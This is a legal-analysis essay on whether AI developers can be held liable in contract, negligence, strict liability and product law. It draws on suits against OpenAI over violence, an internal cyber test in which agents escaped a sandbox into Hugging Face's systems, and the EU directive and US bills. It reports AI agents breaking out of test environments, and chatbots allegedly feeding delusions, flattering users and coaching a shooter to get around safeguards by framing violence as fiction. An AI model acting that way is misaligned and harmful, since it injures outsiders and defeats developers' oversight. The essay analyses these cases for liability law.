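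Hugging Face might still be able to sue OpenAI for breach of contract. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, as its enquiry of 17 July shows, so it had presumably accepted Hugging Face's terms. The claim would depend on whether those terms forbid unauthorised access and whether the agents' break-in counts as OpenAI's conduct under them. Suing in contract would avoid one of the main obstacles to a negligence claim, because courts routinely compensate purely financial loss when somebody breaks a contract. Any cap on liability in the terms could limit the award if it protects customers as well as Hugging Face. The owners of the other accounts that the agents entered would have no such claim unless they had their own contracts with OpenAI.

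## The case for making developers answer for carelessness

An outsider with no contract to sue on will usually have to claim in negligence. Supporters of liability for carelessness would hold a developer to the standard of reasonable care that already applies to drivers and builders, and would have the outsider bear the loss if the developer took that care.

### Why negligence suits a new technology

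In 1916 New York's highest court heard the case of Donald MacPherson, who was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Buick argued that it owed him nothing because he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled, without needing a new law about car wheels, that a manufacturer that could foresee danger to people other than its direct buyer had to take care for their safety too.

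Supporters expect judges to deal with AI models in the same way. Negligence also avoids the argument over whether a model is a product or a service, because a developer can be negligent in providing either. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a student journal post from March 2026, Ayanian doubts that courts will extend strict product liability to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service.

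The standard also rewards precautions. Judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless to skip a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the resulting loss.

Suppose a developer plans a hacking test and could keep an automatic reviewer running for $200,000. Without the reviewer, the model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into an outsider's systems and doing $10 million of damage. With the reviewer, the chance is 1 per cent. The reviewer therefore reduces the expected damage by $400,000, twice its cost, so leaving it off is careless. If the likely damage were only $2 million, the reduction would be $80,000 and the developer could reasonably do without the reviewer. A developer that takes every precaution worth its cost owes nothing if the model breaks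 into an outsider's systems anyway.

Courts rarely have figures this neat. They mostly compare what a company knew with what it did, and several current suits against OpenAI over crimes by ChatGPT users depend on that comparison. The account below of what OpenAI knew is based largely on allegations.

### Duty: the stalking case

American courts seldom require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else, so a claimant is better off complaining about something the developer did.

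Jane Doe, a San Francisco woman suing under a pseudonym, complains about both OpenAI's acts and its omissions. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed on 9 April, alleges that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions and produced dozens of fake psychological reports about her. One scored his integrity at 96 per cent and hers at 26 per cent. He sent such material to her family, friends and business contacts.

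Doe alleges that OpenAI had three warnings:

- On 28 August 2025, its automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and OpenAI closed it. The company rejected his appeal that day, then restored the account the next day.
- Within days he sent OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that identified Doe by her full name. The team replied with advice about logging in.
- On 13 November Doe reported him herself. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, never followed up.

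Death threats followed. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him to a mental health facility.

Doe brings claims for negligence, failure to warn, defective design and unfair competition. She also claims *negligent entrustment*, giving something dangerous to a person known to be unfit to have it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. This claim suits her facts well because OpenAI itself restored the man's account. OpenAI told him at the time that it had closed the account incorrectly, so it may well argue that the flag was a false alarm.

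Her best precedent for the claim that OpenAI should have protected her is probably *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

OpenAI can reply that it is not anyone's therapist and has far more users than a therapist has patients. It claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a petition reproduced with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which grouped a dozen ChatGPT suits together. If one user in a million had a conversation each week that looked like planning for violence, that would be 700 people. If seven of them were serious, reporting all 700 would send the police to 693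 people who were not.

This is a good argument against a duty to report every alarming chat. It is weaker in Doe's case, where OpenAI's system had flagged one man, an employee had reviewed his account, and the alleged target had written to the company. By November Doe needed OpenAI to cut off his access, which would have taken little effort, and she hardly needed a warning about him.

### Breach: the Tumbler Ridge suits

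On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

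*Stacey v. OpenAI* is one of many suits filed in California after the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Witnesses filed 30 more around the start of September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for these new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued too, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police about chats that staff had flagged as dangerous, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

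If the province proves this, it has a strong argument on breach. Employees who had looked at the chats thought the danger was serious enough to call the police, and calling would have been almost no burden. OpenAI could answer that it must also protect users from needless police visits and that managers may reasonably overrule a cautious employee, but a court would want to know the managers' reasons.

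The ban helps OpenAI by showing that it took action, but it also helps the claimants by showing that the company considered her use serious enough to remove her. The claimants may add that a ban is a weak precaution if the user can open a new account. But stopping her might have required identity checks on everyone, which many users would dislike.

Duty is harder to establish here than in Doe's case, because the claimants may be unable to show that the chats named a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents. The claimants can try to avoid this precedent by relying on what ChatGPT told the shooter as well as on OpenAI's failure to warn.

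Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits. The company argues that any case belongs in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). Where the case is heard could affect the size of an award, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The latest ruling, on 3 December, concerned access to the shooter's chats and did not decide whether OpenAI was careless.

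### Causation: when the crime is foreseeable

Ayanian expects negligence claims over violence linked to chatbots to depend on causation. The developer will argue that the criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm.

American courts often reject that defence when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Suppose a landlord ignores a broken front-door lock after three burglaries, and a fourth burglar attacks a tenant. The landlord cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was there to keep burglars out. That reasoning would not apply if the tenant's brother attacked her in a quarrel, because the lock was not there to prevent that.

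Two older cases show how much discretion judges have when the defendant supplied words or images. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's Supreme Court held the station liable and rejected its free-speech defence. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of girls shot at school by a 14-year-old sued the makers of violent games and films he liked. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit, holding that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting.

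The suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 fall between these cases. A gunman killed two people there and injured others, including a bystander who sued in July 2026. Her complaint, *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that in the days and hours before the attack, ChatGPT identified weapons in pictures the gunman uploaded, discussed how many victims would attract national attention and told him when the student union was busy. She says it should have refused, stopped him or reported him, and she blames its design for flattering and agreeing with users.

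OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company has also relied on the First Amendment, a defence that the widow of one victim was still opposing in October (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

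The maker of a violent film shows everyone the same film and doesn't know who is planning a murder, whereas ChatGPT answers each user individually and OpenAI can inspect the exchange. But OpenAI may have stored these chats without any employee reading them. Negligence covers what a defendant *should* have known, so the dispute will likely depend on whether a reasonable developer would have had a system that caught the chats in time.

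Mall tries to show that OpenAI had one. She quotes its statement that it sends conversations about planned violence to human reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI published that statement in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it proves little about April. She also cites an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, which OpenAI released about a week after the attack and then withdrew. The update is useful evidence that OpenAI can adjust how agreeable a model is, but it cannot explain what the gunman read before the attack.

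Mall also alleges that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That will be hard to prove, since people managed such attacks before chatbots existed. She may not have to prove it, because the California cases Ayanian cites require only that the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. However, a Florida court would probably apply its own state's test.

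First County Bank's suit alleges that ChatGPT made a user dangerous. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself in August 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court, alleging that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him and told him she had tried to kill him.

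The alleged warning signs here are in the conversations themselves. If ChatGPT told a delusional man that his mother had tried to kill him, violence against her was a fairly obvious danger. OpenAI would then have a weaker defence in blaming his crime than if he had asked for help with a plan he already had. OpenAI could still point to his alcohol abuse and other troubles that predated the chats, and experts will disagree about how much difference ChatGPT made.

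OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the bank's suit in state court, and he refused on 13 April 2026. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide, and he did not decide either question.

### Twelve cases before one judge

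The bank's suit is one of 12 that a San Francisco judge coordinated on 3 February 2026. The cases remain separate suits, but a single judge handles them together, so lawyers don't have to argue the same points in four counties. The petition for coordination argued that the cases involved the same defendants and product, that OpenAI would raise the same defences, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently because they had few appeal decisions to guide them.

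OpenAI supported the petition. First County Bank and the father of Adam Raine, the teenager whose case involved OpenAI's usage terms, opposed it. Coordination immediately delayed them, because the order stayed all 12 cases until a coordinating judge was in place. Meanwhile, nobody could file motions to force disclosure or argue over whether the complaints were legally valid. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the claimants, confirms that the cases will stay in San Francisco.

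Most of the petition's argument concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. A ruling in one of their cases could help the bank on design or testing, but it might do little to establish a duty to an outsider. Adams did not choose to use the product for companionship, and OpenAI cannot blame her for ignoring a warning on the screen. Her lawyers will want the judge to remember that difference.

The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State suits are in federal court, outside this group, so California's state courts and federal judges could disagree about a developer's duty on similar facts.

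### Whether looking for danger creates liability

Plaintiffs have used companies' own tests against them in court before. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the jury could conclude that managers had known this and sold the car anyway.

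An AI developer produces far more of this evidence. A classifier's flag suggests that the developer had notice of a danger, an account ban suggests that someone took the danger seriously, and an employee's recommendation can show what the company might have done about it. Dangerous-capability test results may show that the developer knew a model could do this kind of damage. The weapons flag is some of Doe's strongest evidence. If OpenAI had never built the classifier, she would have to rely mainly on emails.

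A cynical lawyer might therefore advise a developer to look for problems less. The lawyer might add that a developer that promises to review threats could owe a greater legal duty than one that promises nothing.

This worry is reasonable, but failing to check is a poor defence. A jury can find that a careful company would have checked, and any chats still on the company's servers can show what it would have found. Victims also send reports, as Doe did. A developer that kept fewer records would lose information it needs to fix its models and answer other complaints.

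Courts already remove part of the disincentive. They generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness, so OpenAI's new monitoring should not count as an admission that it was careless in July. No similar rule protects test results from before an accident. Legislatures could create one, as Congress did when it barred the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports from damages suits. The protection should cover the analysis but not the underlying facts, or a developer could hide a warning by putting it in a safety report.

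A developer that does look for problems is wise to record what it decided and why, because a flag with a reasoned decision attached is much easier to defend than one nobody answered. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* gives companies similar advice about documenting their risk controls.

### Damage: when the only loss is money

Death and physical injury clearly count as damage. It is harder to show that fear and distress do, and some of the Tumbler Ridge witnesses may struggle to show this if the attack did not physically hurt them or a close relative. For businesses, the main obstacle is the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

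The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) show how strict the rule can be. A gas well near Los Angeles leaked for about four months, thousands of residents moved out, and local shops lost customers. The shops argued that the gas company had been careless and that their losses were foreseeable. The California Supreme Court still rejected their negligence claim, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

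Judges worry about where such liability would end. If a model takes a hotel's systems offline for a weekend, the hotel loses bookings, and the taxi firm, the laundry and the restaurant next door lose business too. Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

The rule can produce odd results. Suppose the hotel loses $30,000 in bookings. If the flood of requests also overheats and destroys a $4,000 server, the hotel has suffered property damage and can probably claim the bookings it lost as a result. Without the broken server, it may get nothing. Whether deleted or corrupted data counts as property damage is less settled, and could matter a great deal in future break-ins.

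California makes an exception when the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor in negligence for profits it lost because he allegedly took too long over work on its premises. It could sue even though its landlord had hired him. The work was meant for that restaurant, so the loss was predictable and limited to one business. Hugging Face would have trouble using this exception, because OpenAI did not intend its test to affect Hugging Face.

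Hugging Face has one good argument against applying the rule. Unlike the shops near the gas leak, it was the direct target of the intrusion, and a court could compensate it without having to compensate everyone who does business with it. Apart from negligence, the main federal computer-crime statute lets some victims sue for the cost of responding to a break-in. But the statute requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when a model acts on its own.

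### An internal test has no criminal user

When a developer's own test goes wrong, the first three steps become much easier for the victim.

The developer owed the victim a duty of care because it created the danger by setting a model to find and exploit security flaws. The victim does not need to show a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*, because the claim is about the developer's own activity.

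The English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970) is a close parallel. Officers took a group of young offenders to an island and went to bed, leaving them unsupervised. Some escaped and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because damage to nearby boats was a likely result of letting the offenders escape.

To decide whether the company breached its duty of care, a court can compare OpenAI's decision to restart its cyber tests on 7 July with what its staff had learned two days earlier, and ask why the automatic reviewer was off. Monroy thinks jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. They might reason that the company used a sandbox because it expected its agents might misbehave.

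The developer loses its best defence on causation, because no user chose to commit a crime. The victim must still show that reasonable care would have prevented the break-in. A claim that OpenAI should have closed the earlier escape route sooner would fail, because the agents used a new one. A claim that it should not have resumed the tests until it had better monitoring would be stronger.

Hugging Face could lose on **damage**, because its loss was probably almost entirely financial. The losses of the families suing over shootings are beyond dispute, but the families must connect them to OpenAI through a crime somebody else committed.

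If a test injured someone, for example because an agent shut down a hospital's systems, the victim would have a strong case on all four steps.

### Objections and replies

Critics say negligence is too vague for a technology that changes every few months. No court has settled how closely developers must monitor an agent, or when they must report a user to the police. Jurors who know that a disaster happened may also think the warnings were clearer than they were at the time.

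Industry standards can supply some of the missing detail. A court could use a benchmark like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts. But companies can't protect themselves by agreeing on low standards. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lost cargo because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most of the industry did without them. The July breach and the incidents other developers then disclosed have also made the risk harder to deny, so a company that leaves a hacking test open to the internet in 2027 will have few excuses.

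A more serious objection is that the defendant holds the evidence. Doe has no direct access to the man's chats, so her lawyers pieced together their account mainly from reports he sent her and emails to OpenAI that he copied her on. A victim whose stalker hadn't sent her such messages would know almost nothing about the flag or the reinstatement.

Courts can order disclosure, and in the Tumbler Ridge suits they have also begun to make evidence public. OpenAI and Altman wanted to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that they had not given compelling reasons, and ordered the release of most of the material on 8 December. She held back chats about weapons and explosives. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. That finding may help claimants in other cases.

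The logs could help establish what OpenAI should have foreseen. The Canadian Press cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If that is accurate, OpenAI can hardly claim it had no reason to expect her to evade them.

Disclosure can still be slow. OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy regulator to hand over documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Disclosure can also be very expensive. According to the petition in the coordinated cases, there would be disputes over terabytes of data and testimony from many experts. However careless the developer was, the hotel would be foolish to spend $150,000 on lawyers and experts to recover $30,000.

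Judges can help the injured party a little by making the defendant explain what happened. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused it. The California Supreme Court let him proceed against the doctors and nurses in charge of him and left them to explain the injury. A company that finds another firm's test agent on its servers could ask for similar treatment. The developer would reply that agents can escape from careful tests too, so an escape alone does not prove carelessness.

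The hardest objection comes from Hawthorne, who questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents harm outsiders. Suppose a developer isolates its network, keeps every monitor running and stops the test within a minute of the first alert, but the model has already used an unknown flaw to wipe a hotel's booking records. Under a negligence rule, the hotel would bear the loss because the developer was careful.

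Supporters of a negligence rule can answer that reasonable care sometimes means not running a test at all. Going ahead may be careless if a developer knows that its best sandbox may fail and that the damage could be enormous. This argument works for extreme dangers but is unlikely to help the hotel, because few courts would call a useful safety test unreasonable over a small risk to somebody's bookings, even though the test benefits the developer and not the hotel.

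## The case for liability without fault

Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the hotel's wiped booking records even though it had taken every reasonable precaution. Supporters of this rule for AI argue that a company that chooses to do something dangerous and profits from it should pay for the accidents.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But existing American law mostly requires proof of carelessness. To win without that proof, a victim would usually have to show either that the developer was engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity or that it sold a defective product.

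### Is a hacking test like blasting?

The law on abnormally dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner's contractors built a reservoir above old mine shafts, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords made the mill owner pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts have applied similar reasoning to blasting, because a rock may land on a neighbour's roof even if the crew sets every charge correctly.

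Porcaro (2026), a Duke law professor, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in the same category. The article appeared eight days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach. Porcaro notes that developers themselves say their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are imperfect, so some risk to other people's systems remains however careful the developer is. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciphering the latest AI research to decide what a careful developer would have done.

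Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, made a similar argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He is especially worried about disasters so large that no company could pay the full damages. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 million, and a 1 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident through the same flaw. To make the developer take the larger risk into account, a court using Weil's method would add $100 million in punitive damages to the award for the smaller accident. This would be hard under current law. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the U.S. Supreme Court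 held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $5 million of damage, the punitive damages would be 20 times the compensation.

Many American courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The table applies them to hacking tests.

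| Factor | A victim could argue | The developer could reply |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Developers run so many tests that break-ins become likely | Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to one, or about one in 23,500 |
| Harm likely to be serious | An agent that can take over a company's servers could take over a hospital's | Nobody was hurt in July |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September, two months after the breach | Several break-ins followed avoidable mistakes, such as Irregular's configuration error |
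| Not in common use | Few companies test frontier models this way | Hundreds of millions of people use AI models |
| Unsuitable place | The test network had a route to the internet | The developer used a sandbox |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | The developer keeps most of the profit | Tests reveal dangers before release |

A 2010 revision reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

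Driving kills many people, but courts apply negligence to it because nearly everyone does it. For the same reason, they are unlikely to treat asking an assistant to book a room as abnormally dangerous. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might share liability, which could leave Anna paying for a break-in she had no reason to expect. His argument is more convincing for tests like OpenAI's, which only a few companies run.

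The developer's best precedent is probably *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a railway tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. This is awkward for Hugging Face, because stronger evidence that OpenAI was careless in July also makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that care would have prevented the harm.

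A victim could cite developers' own predictions against them. Kahn cites an Axios report, which did not cite specific sources, that top AI executives and researchers believe a major incident is inevitable. If a victim's lawyers found such a statement in a developer's emails, the company would struggle to argue in court that reasonable care removes the risk.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. Hugging Face would therefore face much the same obstacle as in a negligence claim. A hospital patient injured by an escaped agent would have a far better claim. Porcaro thinks that judges might extend the doctrine and that state legislatures could also do so.

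Strict liability covers physical harm only if it is the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened a farmer's mother mink into killing their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for its effect on easily frightened animals. Similarly, if a hacking agent wrecked a hotel's heating system, the damage would be the kind that makes such an agent dangerous, but damage from a lobby fight over an insulting email it wrote would not be.

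### Is the model a defective product?

A victim who sues over a defective product does not have to show that the activity was unusual. Cars are common, and a manufacturer is still liable if a defective one injures somebody. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car whose drive shaft had allegedly come loose swerved into oncoming traffic. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer, reasoning that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect the car. When the agency's assistant floods the hotel's website, the hotel is in the same position as the oncoming driver.

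The hotel would have to show that:

- the model is a product
- the developer sold or distributed it
- it was defective
- the defect caused damage for which the law gives compensation

American courts have not settled whether a model is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. That ruling came early in the case, and Ayanian expects courts to resist treating models as products.

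Proving a defect may be harder. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the rest, like a car with a cracked wheel. But every customer of a developer gets essentially the same model, so a claim will usually be about its design. Courts in most states then ask whether a reasonable alternative design, such as one with a limit of one booking attempt a minute, would have prevented the harm. This test is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

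California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help a claimant, such as a hotel, that cannot afford its own AI experts.

UIC Law Library points out that a system can change after release, which makes it hard to identify a fixed design. The problem is smaller when a model's parameters stay the same between versions, because experts can test the version that caused the damage if the developer has kept it.

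Hugging Face could not easily bring a product liability claim, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the internal prototype that did most of the damage. Product liability is therefore better suited to accidents with released models, while the law on abnormally dangerous activities is better suited to accidents in tests.

### The same test under two rules

Suppose a developer is planning a test that has a 10 per cent chance of causing outsiders a $50 million loss. Precautions costing $1 million would cut that chance to 4 per cent. The expected loss would fall from $5 million to $2 million, so the precautions would save three times what they cost.

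The developer has reason to take the precautions under either rule. Leaving them out would count as careless under negligence, and under strict liability would save $1 million but add $3 million to what the developer can expect to pay outsiders.

The difference is who bears the remaining $2 million. Suppose the test is worth $1.5 million to the developer before it pays for the precautions.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
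|---|---|---|
| Value of the test to the developer | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost of precautions | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected payments to outsiders | None | $2 million |
| Developer's expected result | $0.5 million gain | $1.5 million loss |
| Outsiders' expected loss after compensation | $2 million | None |

The developer runs the test under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. If nobody else benefits, the test should not go ahead, because it produces $1.5 million of value and costs $3 million in precautions and expected damage. The economist Steven Shavell described this weakness of negligence law in 1980. It encourages people to be careful each time they do something risky, but gives them little reason to do it less often.

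Suppose the test also gives the public $3 million of safety benefit, perhaps because other developers can fix the weakness it reveals. The total benefit is then $4.5 million, so the test is worth running. But under strict liability, the developer would pay all the costs and receive only a third of the benefit, so it would not run the test.

Under a negligence rule, the developer runs this useful test only because hotels and other outsiders bear a $2 million risk they never agreed to. A government could avoid that by keeping strict liability and paying for the safety research. Any payment between $1.5 million and $3 million would make the test worthwhile for the developer and still leave the public better off.

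This calculation depends on the developer or its insurer being able to pay $50 million, and on the law counting the whole loss. If $40 million of the loss is purely financial and courts ignore that part, a strictly liable developer expects to pay $1 million without the precautions and $400,000 with them. It would not spend $1 million to save $600,000, so it would skip precautions that save outsiders $3 million. For companies in Hugging Face's position, changing what counts as damage may matter more than removing the need to prove fault.

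### The new European directive

The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces the old rules this month. It was due to cover products marketed after 9 December 2026, and the old law those marketed before that date, which apparently left products launched on 9 December under neither. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the date to 8 December. Models already on sale stay under the old law, although a substantial update can bring them under the new one.

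The directive treats software as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It names AI systems as an example and treats their developers as manufacturers. A company that puts its own brand on a product also counts as a manufacturer, so an injured person could sue the travel agency as well as the developer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that this protection is limited, since a business that sells an agent under its own name is liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

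A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Several provisions are unfavourable to AI developers:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- If a defect and an outsider's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. A developer could not reduce an award by blaming Anna for exploiting a security flaw that made its assistant defective.
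- The ban on contractual limits, described earlier, extends to national law, so a country cannot cap what a manufacturer owes the injured person.

The developer has a defence if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter when a model behaves in a way nobody had seen before. It will be harder to use for sandbox escapes after a year in which several developers disclosed that their models had got into other companies' systems during tests.

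The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

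**A business victim gets almost nothing from the directive.** It compensates only people, not companies. Suppose the hotel's owner, Marta, uses her personal laptop for both family and hotel business, and an AI assistant breaks into it and ruins it. She can claim for the laptop and for family photographs she had not backed up. She cannot claim for the booking records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and her company cannot claim for lost bookings. She also could not claim under the directive for a leak of her private emails by itself, though other laws might help her.

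**It is less clear whether the directive covers an unreleased model.** A developer has a defence if it neither marketed the model nor put it into service, but a test on European servers might count as putting it into service.

An older case, *Veedfald* (2001), gives both sides an argument. A Danish hospital made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a defective batch ruined one. The Court of Justice held that the hospital could be liable under the 1985 directive even though it had never sold the fluid. But the judges also indicated that a manufacturer has a defence when somebody uses a product against the manufacturer's wishes before the manufacturing process is complete. A developer could compare that with a half-trained model that gets out of a sandbox. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, a product is normally put into service when it leaves the manufacturer's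 control.

The defence would probably succeed for an unfinished model in an isolated research test. It looks weaker once staff use the model for real work. If the company already sells the same model in Europe, it would have to argue that the version without safeguards is a different product. The directive might apply even to a test in California, since a victim in Paris could argue that a model running commands on a Paris server is in use in the Union.

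Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. When Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reviewed their progress in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Until a country passes its own law, a private claimant generally cannot enforce the directive against a company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

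National laws will also differ. Finland plans to keep holding manufacturers liable even for defects nobody could have discovered, while Germany mostly keeps the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden may also make it easier for claimants to rely on technical difficulty. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could lead claimants to seek out the most favourable court.

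European politicians are still arguing about the cases the directive leaves out. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for any victim, including a company, to prove a claim based on fault. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over responsibility, including for harm during testing. Lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member of the European Parliament made a comparison with phone chargers, arguing that we never call one innovative if it explodes in someone's house.

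### Two proposals in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025 after parents testified about children harmed by chatbots. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car and asked why the law should treat it differently.

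A claimant could win against a developer by proving any one of four things:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

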